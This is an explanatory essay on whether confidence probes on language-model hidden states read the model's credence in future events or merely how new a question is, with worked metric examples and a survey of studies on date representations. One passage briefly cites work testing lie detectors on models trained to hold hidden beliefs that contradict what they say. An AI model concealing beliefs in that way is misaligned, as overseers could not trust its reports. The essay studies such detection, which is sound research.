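# Do Confidence Probes Read a Model's Credence in Future Events or Only Their Novelty?

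## Confidence probes and questions about events after the training cutoff

A confidence probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right. Researchers often test such probes on questions about events that happened after the model's training data ended, because the model cannot have memorised the answers. But the activations also carry information about dates and about how familiar a subject is. A probe's output may therefore reflect how new a question is, while its users interpret it as the probability that the answer is right.

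*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) builds forecasting questions from news reports. One question is who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, came out in April 2025, so its training data cannot contain the July vote. If Qwen3 answers with a politician's name and a probe gives that answer 0.1, the model may be spreading its probability over several candidates, with little on this one. Or its activations may register only that July 2025 lies beyond the training data, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that answers to such questions are usually wrong. In that case, the score would have been about 0.1 whichever name the model gave and however much probability it put on that name.

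A probe's score can reflect both the model's credence and the question's novelty, since it is reasonable to give any particular answer a low probability when you have no information about the event. The two readings predict different scores when a question is new but easy. For example, a model should assign a high probability to Ukraine still having a parliament on 17 July 2025. A probe that measured this probability would score the answer "yes" near 1, while a probe that measured novelty would score it low.

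*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related distinction for plain statements. It counts a statement as false for a model when the model's knowledge sufficiently supports its denial, and as "neither" when both the statement and its denial lack sufficient support. With both thresholds at 0.9, a statement with support of 0.05 is false and one with support of 0.5 is neither. A low score from a confidence probe does not show which case applies.

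A model's credence is the probability it gives to an event or an answer. Its stated confidence is the probability it writes in its output, such as "80%". Confidence probes are meant to estimate the credence more accurately than the stated confidence does.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Kazei took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but has not yet produced any of the answer, which could affect the measurement.

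A linear probe takes one such list, h, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the sum w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this formula to predict whether an option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

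To find w and b, the researcher asks the model questions with known answers, stores the hidden state for each, and marks the model's answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Logistic regression then finds the w and b that make these marks most probable, by minimising the average of −log p over the right answers and −log(1 − p) over the wrong ones. The language model's own weights don't change. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on questions left out of the fit, because a probe with many weights can fit its training data by accident. Kazei had 2,048 numbers per hidden state and only 784 questions, so a probe could have reproduced almost any set of marks. Kazei therefore compressed each hidden state to 16 numbers before fitting.

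Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a simpler method. They set w to the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model got right and the average for questions it got wrong. Training on 160 trivia questions already gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. The resulting direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but failed on school mathematics problems.

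Neither recipe refers to confidence, so the probe can learn any feature of the hidden state that correlates with right answers. Kazei points out that if a question set mixes easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about later events, the labels "right" and "before the cutoff" nearly coincide, and the probe in effect detects the cutoff.

### Scoring a probe

Three metrics recur in this literature, and they measure different things. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain the first, AUROC, as a bet in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a study of probes on models trained to forecast. The bet is that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores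 higher in three of the four possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.75.

Only the order of the scores matters here. This suits the difference-of-means probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who deliberately left out the σ step, so their scores are positions along a line rather than probabilities. It also allows comparison with very crude predictors, such as prompt length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. A good part of what looks like self-knowledge in such a score can therefore come from properties of the question that are measurable without the model.

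Calibration error (ECE, for expected calibration error) asks whether the numbers mean what they say. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |share right − average confidence|

If a probe gives a confidence of 0.8 to ten answers, six of which are right, and 0.3 to ten others, three of which are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. The ECE is their average, 0.1, because the two groups are the same size.

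The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 for the same event, both of which amount to "yes". They score 0.2025 and 0.0025 if the event happens, and 0.3025 and 0.9025 if it does not.

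A forecaster can do well on ECE and the Brier score while knowing nothing about individual questions. Suppose one event in ten happens and the forecaster says 0.1 every time. The ECE is 0 and the Brier score is 0.09, well below the 0.25 from always saying 0.5, but AUROC is 0.5 because every question gets the same forecast. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* splits the Brier score into three parts: how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and how uncertain the outcomes were. In this example, the 0.09 comes entirely from the third part, which is low because most of the events don't happen.

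### Why the questions come from after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A post-cutoff question has an answer that was settled only after that date. If a model answers a pre-cutoff question correctly, it may have seen the answer in training, and a high probe score may then reflect recall. Testing a model's forecasting ability, or whether its uncertainty about the future is calibrated, requires questions it cannot answer from recall.

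Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to answer 477 forecasting questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on pre-cutoff questions. To check whether post-cutoff questions were simply harder, they compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of 0.136 (lower is better), although the two did about equally well on questions that were post-cutoff for both. The advantage therefore depends on whether a question falls before the model's own cutoff rather than on the question's date.

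A model's exact training cutoff can be unclear. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about stale information and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The published date may cover only the main training data and leave out later user-preference data, so the only strict limit on how recent the data can be is the model's release date. In one example, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 at first reported no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the researchers stated in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it might have guessed, because news outlets were already discussing the meeting in October.

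Chandak and colleagues relied on that limit for Qwen3, which has no official cutoff, and tested on questions from May to August 2025. When asked for their cutoff, the models most often gave October 2023 or June 2024, and they usually treated 2024 as the future. Questions about events well before a model's release can therefore look new to it. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting agents, drops every question that was open before the model's cutoff, since news bearing on the answer may have reached the training data.

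Some uses of AI systems unavoidably involve events after the training cutoff. People have begun to rely on these systems for research judgement, and the results of research that nobody has done yet are post-cutoff for every model. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to predict how much each of 288 proposed changes would move a machine-learning system's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half the variance in outcomes (R² = 0.49) and got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Predictions this accurate can help people choose experiments, but errors are frequent enough that it would be useful to know which predictions to trust. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) made the cutoff explicit in a similar task, where every test item pairs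 two research ideas, at least one of which was published after the cutoff of the model under study.

Asking a model how sure it is works badly with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Larger models can do better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12 for the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia. A probe would be a useful check on stated confidence, provided it reads something specific to the prediction in question. A probe that detected only newness would lower the score of every research proposal alike, so it would not help in choosing between them.

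### Three training targets

The word "confidence" hides a choice about what the probe learns to predict. Suppose the question is whether Ukraine's parliament will confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July 2025, and the model answers "no" with a stated confidence of 80%. Parliament did confirm her, so the same hidden state gets a different label under each target:

| What the probe learns to predict | Label for this question |
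|---|---|
| The model's answer is right | 0 |
| The event happens | 1 |
| The confidence the model states | 0.8 |

Most of the probes above are trained to predict whether the model is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained an early version, an extra output on the model that predicts whether it can answer a question correctly. Training used 30 sampled answers per question, so a question that the model got right 12 times out of 30 pulled the prediction towards 0.4 rather than 0 or 1.

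A probe trained to pick the true answer and a probe trained to pick the model's own answer can disagree even when they read the same hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained both. The probe for the model's answer often exceeded 90% accuracy. The probe for the true answer was less accurate, but it was right more often than the model, so it cannot have merely copied the model's answers.

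Kumaran and colleagues also compared correctness with stated confidence, and found that a probe's position affects how well it predicts stated confidence. A probe at the last token before the answer predicted little of the confidence that Gemma would later state (R² of about 0.2), while a probe at the line break just after the answer predicted much more (about 0.75). Stated confidence also changed when they altered the hidden state after the answer, but not when they altered it before. A probe that reads only the question, as Kazei's does, is therefore poorly suited to predicting the confidence the model will state.

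None of the three targets is the model's credence, because nobody has labels for it. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) list the usual ways to estimate it: asking the model for a number, sampling its answer many times and counting how often each answer appears, or reading off the probability it gives to the word "True". They think language models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that these techniques might fail to measure credences even if models have them. A model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

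A probe can also predict a model's accuracy without reading its beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a belief representation should be not only accurate but also coherent, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Accuracy alone is weak evidence because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any practical test set. In their earlier work, probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences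 ("Paris is not the capital of France").

They also doubt that claims about future events belong in an accuracy test. Such a test needs claims whose truth is settled and which the model ought to get right given its training. The answer to a post-cutoff question is settled once the event has happened, but it may never be something the model ought to get right.

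## How a probe for novelty can pass as a probe for confidence

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions, half about events before its training cutoff and half about events after it. It gets 70% of the pre-cutoff questions right and 20% of the post-cutoff ones. A researcher trains a confidence probe on the answers, but the probe picks up only temporal novelty from the hidden states, meaning whether a question concerns a time after the cutoff. The probe then fits its training labels best by scoring every pre-cutoff question 0.7 and every post-cutoff question 0.2.

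### What a cutoff-only probe scores

This probe's calibration error is zero. Of the 500 answers with a score of 0.7, 350 (70%) are right. Of the 500 with a score of 0.2, 100 (20%) are right.

The probe's Brier score is also fairly good. It is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21 in the pre-cutoff group, and the same calculation gives 0.16 in the post-cutoff group, for an average of 0.185. A probe that gave every answer 0.45, the overall share of right answers, would score 0.2475.

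For AUROC, pair each of the 450 right answers with each of the 550 wrong ones:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff | 140,000 | The right answer |
| Pre-cutoff | Pre-cutoff | 52,500 | Neither |
| Post-cutoff | Post-cutoff | 40,000 | Neither |
| Post-cutoff | Pre-cutoff | 15,000 | The wrong answer |

With ties counting half, AUROC is (140,000 + 46,250) / 247,500, or about 0.75. Any probe with only two scores allows a simpler calculation, which here is ½ + ½ × (0.78 − 0.27), where 0.78 is the share of right answers that are pre-cutoff and 0.27 is the share of wrong answers that are pre-cutoff.

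An AUROC of 0.75 would fall within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports for probes on small models. But all scores within each group are the same, so every pair within a group is a tie and the AUROC there is 0.5. Good calibration and a decent AUROC therefore don't show that a probe reads the model's credence.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same effect. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one right on the second. Every answer to the first question is given a score of 1, and every answer to the second a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. The paper also tests token-level certainty, which is how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are. Across five models and four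 ways of computing it, certainty was always better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it separated right from wrong answers to the same question at close to chance level.

Trained probes show a milder version of this effect. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and compared a probe's AUROC within questions with its overall AUROC. The probe ranked answers to the same question well above chance, but on every dataset it did so less accurately than it ranked answers overall. The overall figure therefore mainly reflected differences between questions, probably in difficulty rather than date. A cutoff can have the same effect because it divides questions into an easier and a harder group.

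Statisticians have a name for the error that calibration misses. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a classifier that gives a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. It is calibrated, but the group could consist of some people who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. They divide the expected loss of a forecaster into three parts:

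expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that get the same score. The irreducible loss comes from chance in the outcomes. The cutoff-only probe has no calibration loss, so its Brier score of 0.185 is the sum of these two losses, but we can't tell from that total how large each one is. If half of the questions scored 0.7 had a success rate of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, the grouping loss among them would be at least 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use such divisions to calculate a lower bound on grouping loss. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language classifiers, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

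A forecast based only on the calendar month can beat language models on these metrics. *AI4Fire* (2026), a benchmark of wildfire tasks, includes such a baseline. Its ECE was 0.037 and its Brier score 0.182, and no language model did better on either when its stated probabilities were used without adjustment. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.193, although it separated likely cases from unlikely ones better (0.068 against 0.046 on the part of the Brier score that measures this). The baseline had the better Brier score because its probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely.

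### Training on both sides of the cutoff

Whether a real probe resembles the invented one depends partly on its training questions. In the example, they come from both sides of the cutoff, so logistic regression has to fit w·h + b to about 0.85 for pre-cutoff questions, because σ(0.85) = 0.7, and to about −1.39 for post-cutoff ones. Anything in the hidden state that changes at the cutoff can produce this difference of about 2.2.

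The difference-of-means probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is just as exposed. Write μ_pre and μ_post for the average hidden states of the two groups, and suppose that right and wrong answers within a group have the same average. Then the averages the probe uses are:

right answers: 0.78 μ_pre + 0.22 μ_post

wrong answers: 0.27 μ_pre + 0.73 μ_post

Subtracting gives w = 0.51 (μ_pre − μ_post). This "correctness direction" points from new questions to old ones and contains no information about correctness within either group.

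Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) found this problem with a different target in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. Their probes predict whether a fact, such as who coaches a football club, has changed since the model's training. Only questions about years after the cutoff can involve such a change, so a probe trained on all years partly detects the year in the prompt. When they restricted training and testing to years after the cutoff, AUROC fell by an average of 0.07 across six models. For Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.96 to 0.83, and the layer with the best probe moved from 10 to 33. Choosing a layer by its score on all years can therefore favour the layer where the date is easiest to read.

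A text-only baseline catches the part of this confound that comes from years printed in the question. Kazei's benchmark goes further by adding obscure old facts that the model tends to get wrong, so a fact's being old no longer implies that the model gets it right.

### Training on old facts and testing on future events

A researcher can train a probe only on questions about events before the model's cutoff, then apply it to future events. The probe then can't do well in training by detecting the cutoff, but it can still do well by detecting familiarity, which is how well the model recognises the people, places or events in a question. Models answer questions about famous people more accurately than questions about obscure people, so a probe trained on old facts may learn to give unfamiliar subjects low scores. If future events are also unfamiliar to the model, the probe will give them all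 low scores, however predictable they are.

If the training questions barely vary along some direction of the hidden state, the training data hardly constrain the probe's weights along it. Future questions may differ from old ones in that direction, which can shift w·h + b by a similar amount for all of them. A shift of −2 turns a score of 0.88 into 0.5 and a score of 0.5 into 0.12. This ruins calibration but keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC among the future questions doesn't change. AUROC computed only on future questions is therefore more informative than ECE for this design.

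*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports such a shift in a probe trained on plain true and false statements and then applied to the same kind of statement in a chat format. The probe still ranked true above false, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, but its scores had a different offset. At some earlier layers of Llama, the ranking also fell to chance. According to the paper, a probe trained on plain facts may capture a different property when applied to statements that people of a past era believed. Forecasts are at least as far from plain facts, because there is no fact for the model to recall when it answers.

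### Training only on post-cutoff questions

If every training question is post-cutoff, a probe can't use the side of the cutoff to predict whether the model answers correctly, but it can still use familiarity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gets 40% right on 250 questions about familiar subjects and 10% right on 250 about unfamiliar ones. A probe that detects only familiarity gives 0.4 to the first group and 0.1 to the second.

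The 125 right answers include 100 on familiar subjects, and the 375 wrong ones include 150. The shortcut from the earlier example gives an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (100/125 − 150/375) = ½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. The ECE is again 0, and the Brier score is 0.165. Removing the pre-cutoff questions rules out the cutoff as an explanation for the AUROC, but familiarity with the subject explains it nearly as well.

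Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that a calibrated familiarity probe was competitive with other methods of deciding, before a model answers, whether it should abstain. Detectors applied after the answer predicted errors better on average. But familiarity with a subject is not a probability for an event, since a model may recognise every candidate in an election without being able to predict who will win.

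Properties other than novelty can also make a probe appear to measure confidence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of a reasoning trace, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness, so a probe can score well using only these. Dates may also still matter in a set of supposedly post-cutoff questions. Paleka and colleagues showed that published cutoffs are unreliable, so such a set may include events that the model saw in training. The probe can then separate seen events from unseen ones, much as it would with questions from both sides of the cutoff.

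### How strong the link is in practice

The first example assumes a 50-point gap, and novelty would contribute less if the gap were smaller. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned each advance into up to four kinds of question: whether it would happen, which of four technical approaches would achieve it, how to achieve it (in free text), and when it would appear. They wrote each yes/no question in an original and an altered version and averaged accuracy over both, so a model couldn't gain by always answering yes.

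Four of their six models have cutoffs that leave questions on both sides. The table gives the score before the cutoff and then the score after it, with the earlier score worked out from the change they published:

| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Free text (0–10) | Date (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.830 → 0.792 | 0.503 → 0.491 | 5.04 → 5.04 | 0.231 → 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 → 0.699 | 0.495 → 0.526 | 3.95 → 4.02 | 0.201 → 0.270 |
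| DeepSeek R1 | 0.619 → 0.589 | 0.488 → 0.480 | 4.17 → 4.18 | 0.145 → 0.328 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.497 → 0.466 | 0.476 → 0.526 | 3.88 → 3.86 | 0.126 → 0.336 |

Multiple choice is the only format in which every model's accuracy drops after the cutoff, as expected, and it drops by just 3 to 6 points. With equal numbers of questions before and after the cutoff, a probe that detected only which side a question was on would get an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54. On yes/no questions, the models were near chance both before and after the cutoff, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

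The date scores improved after the cutoff, by a lot for the two models with the earliest cutoffs. The models predicted dates that were too late on average, so their guesses came closer to the truth when the true dates were later. Better forecasting probably explains little of the improvement. A probe trained to predict success on these questions could learn to associate newer questions with success.

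Web search widened the gap between GPT-5.4's accuracy on pre-cutoff and post-cutoff advances. On a subset of 500 advances, the model without search answered 85% of the pre-cutoff multiple-choice questions correctly and 82% of the post-cutoff ones. When Wu and colleagues let it search only for material from before its cutoff, the figures were 94% and 77%. That material can include the paper announcing the result only if the advance came before the cutoff. Search would raise the AUROC of a cutoff-only probe from 0.53 to 0.67 (again with equal groups), even though the model and questions are the same.

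The link is much stronger in ordinary forecasting. In their study of simulated ignorance, Li and colleagues found that models had an average Brier score of 0.11 on pre-cutoff questions and 0.24 on post-cutoff ones. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same sets, so the later questions were only slightly harder for people who had to forecast both. The models' disadvantage varied by subject, from 0.111 in geopolitics to 0.010 in business.

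A model can also be more accurate on claims made after its training cutoff. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of fact-checking, GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of post-cutoff claims and 73% of pre-cutoff ones. This may be partly because a claim made after the cutoff can concern an event before it.

Given this range, an AUROC from a mixed set of questions means little without the model's accuracy on each side of the cutoff. A reader can use those two accuracies and the group sizes to calculate the AUROC of a cutoff-only probe and compare it with the reported one.

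### Novelty as a reason for low confidence

Novelty need not be a rival to credence, because it can also be a good reason for a low credence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model expressed more uncertainty about private and future matters than about common facts, which fits this account. (The same model was most confident about plausible fabrications, so its expressed confidence was hardly a safe guide.)

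Two causal paths can therefore lead to the same low score:

novelty → credence → probe

novelty → probe

On the upper path, the model registers that the event is new, lowers its credence, and the probe picks up the credence. On the lower path, the probe picks up the novelty itself, and the model's credence makes no difference. A simple linear model shows why they are hard to separate. Let n be 0 for a pre-cutoff question and 1 for a post-cutoff one, let c be the model's credence in its answer (in log-odds), and let k stand for everything else that bears on that credence:

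c = k − γn

s = αc − βn = αk − (αγ + β)n

Here s is the probe's score before σ is applied. The number γ measures how much novelty lowers the credence, α how strongly the probe responds to credence, and β how strongly it responds to novelty directly. If k is the same on average for old and new questions, the average score drops by αγ + β at the cutoff. A drop of 2 could come from a probe that reads credence perfectly (α = 1, γ = 2, β = 0) or from one that responds to novelty and not to credence (α = 0, β = 2).

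The two paths can be separated within a stratum, a subset of questions alike in one respect. If all the questions are equally new, n is constant and the score can vary only through αk. An AUROC above 0.5 within the stratum is then evidence that α is above zero, provided that familiarity or something similar doesn't explain it. It isn't evidence that β is zero, because a probe can respond to both k and n. Such a probe can rank new questions correctly but score them too low.

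The paths also differ in what they predict for particular cases:

| Case | Novelty acts through credence | Novelty acts on the probe directly |
|---|---|---|
| A new question with a near-certain answer | High score | Low score |
| Two equally new and equally familiar questions, with different credences | Different scores | The same score |
| New evidence in the prompt, with the date unchanged | The score follows the credence | The score stays the same |
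| A change to novelty in the hidden state, with credence held fixed | The score stays the same | The score changes |

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) make the third case precise in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They gave models the same problem with different amounts of evidence, and required that a model's confidence change by as much as its chance of answering correctly. They proved that calibration doesn't guarantee this. A forecaster that assigns every version of a problem the average success rate for that problem is perfectly calibrated but ignores the evidence. A probe that responds only to dates would fail their requirement in the same way.

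The novelty of an event doesn't always justify less confidence in an answer about it. One question from Wu and colleagues asks whether a study will show, by December 2025, that a certain type of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without further harm to breathing. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning was sound, and if the event is unlikely, "no" is likely to be correct. A probe that lowered its score for that answer just because the event was new would therefore move in the wrong direction.

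Yes/no questions offer another check. If a model gives the answer it finds more likely, its credence in that answer is at least 0.5. A probe output of 0.2 therefore can't be that credence, although it may be a good estimate of accuracy on questions where the model is usually wrong.

Novelty seems to lower confidence by different amounts in different models. Wu and colleagues' calibration figures imply that GPT-5.4's average confidence on multiple-choice questions fell from about 85% before its cutoff to 82% after it, in step with its accuracy. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but its average confidence only fell from about 92% to 90%. Only 119 of the 500 advances were pre-cutoff for DeepSeek, so the size of its drop is uncertain. If a probe on DeepSeek gave much lower scores after the cutoff, it might be detecting either doubt that the model doesn't express or the date.

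Determining whether a probe reads confidence or novelty requires an intervention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses one on a related question, whether confidence causes a model to abstain. The experiment altered Gemma's hidden states and compared each question with and without the change to measure how much of the shift in abstention was explained by the shift in confidence. Because easy questions might have produced both shifts, the analysis then controlled for difficulty, estimated from 20 runs per question, and the result barely changed. Researchers would need to control for novelty in the same way before they could attribute a probe's low scores to the model's credence.

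## Evidence that models represent dates and their own place in time

A confidence probe can respond to novelty only if something in the hidden states marks a question as new. Whether a question is new can depend on the event's calendar date, on whether that date falls before or after the year the model treats as the present, and on whether the model learned about the event early in training, late in training or never. An event can be new in one of these senses but not in another. For a model trained on text up to 2023, the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles are in the future, but its training data probably mentions them often. A model may also first encounter an obscure event of 1850 in the last days of its training.

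### Calendar dates

Much of the work on dates in hidden states goes back to an experiment on Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the titles of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name, title or headline through the model and fitted a linear probe on the hidden state at its last token to predict the date of death, release or publication.

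A date is a number rather than a right-or-wrong label, so they used ridge regression instead of logistic regression. It finds the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the true date and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which makes accidental fits less likely.

On held-out items, the probes for the 70-billion-parameter model predicted dates with an R² of 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for headlines. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.79, 0.79 and 0.56. Small neural networks used as probes did little better than the linear probes.

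A probe could get such results from hidden states that contain no dates but only mark which century a person belonged to, because it could learn each century's date from its labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole centuries, decades or years out of the training data and tested the probe on them. For each item, their error measure is the share of other items whose predicted dates are closer to its true date than its own predicted date is, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. Leaving out a whole kind of item, such as books, raised the error more, from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books, although the predictions stayed in roughly the right order.

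The input in these experiments was only a name, a title or a headline. One headline mentions socially distanced pilgrims arriving in Mecca, which most readers would place in 2020 without seeing a year. A baseline that only searches the text for years would therefore miss some date information available to a probe. But every item dates from 2020 or earlier, so the results concern calendar dates and not the model's sense of the present. Gurnee and Tegmark also warned that a probe may find a date in the hidden states that the model never uses.

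Later studies intervened on models to test whether they use their representations of dates. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. It found two heads in Llama 2 7B that matter for facts that change, such as who was president of South Korea in a given year, but not for permanent facts. Switching them off cut the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% on changing facts, and only from 61.8% to 61.7% on permanent facts. In the smaller Phi-3-mini, switching off a single head cut the probability on changing facts from 35.4% to 26.0%. Most of the probability remained in both cases, so the models must have other ways of using dates. The heads also responded to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", which contains no number.

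Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, studied the same ability in finer detail. A transcoder is a wide substitute for part of a layer. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, some features responded to years in general, some to one particular year, and others to the people, places and events of a period, including one that responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic. Inverting 31 of the general features lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers for 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while inverting 31 arbitrary features lowered it to 0.74. Amplifying the features for a chosen year was much less effective, raising the overlap for 2020 from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with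 0.35 when the question stated the year.

Features tied to a period make it hard to separate date from familiarity. A model can hardly have formed features for events it never read about, so a question about 2027 might stand out because few of these features respond to it. The year printed in the question may also have its own effect. Govindan and colleagues found more year-related features in the middle layers as that year approached and passed the cutoff.

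Subtracting the same "year direction" from every hidden state before training a confidence probe would probably leave much of the influence of a question's date in place. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Copying the hidden state at the person's name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt made the 2010 answer more likely and the 2020 answer less likely, with little change to the answers for other years. They then estimated a general shift between the two years from prompts about other subjects. In all four models, this shift recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of copying the hidden state.

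### Which years a model treats as the past

A model needs a reference point as well as a date to register 2025 as new. Research on hidden triggers has relied on models' ability to distinguish past events from future ones.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for a reference point by having 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with a distance that shrinks as years recede from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, it is

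d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With R = 2025, the years 2015 and 2020 are 0.69 apart, while 1915 and 1920 are only 0.05 apart. This distance predicted most models' ratings better than distances that treat the years as plain numbers or strings of digits. In several larger models, the neurons that respond to years were least active around the present.

The reference point R was fixed at 2025, not estimated. A separate estimate, based on where each model treated neighbouring years as least alike, gave 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These estimates vary too much to identify the reference point with the training cutoff.

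Verb tense gives a much sharper boundary. A model given the words "In 1960 there" will continue with "was", and one given "In 2040 there" will probably continue with "will". van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to define a tense-based current year. It is the first year y for which

P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

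These five words took up more than 90% of the probability of the next token on average in every model they tested.

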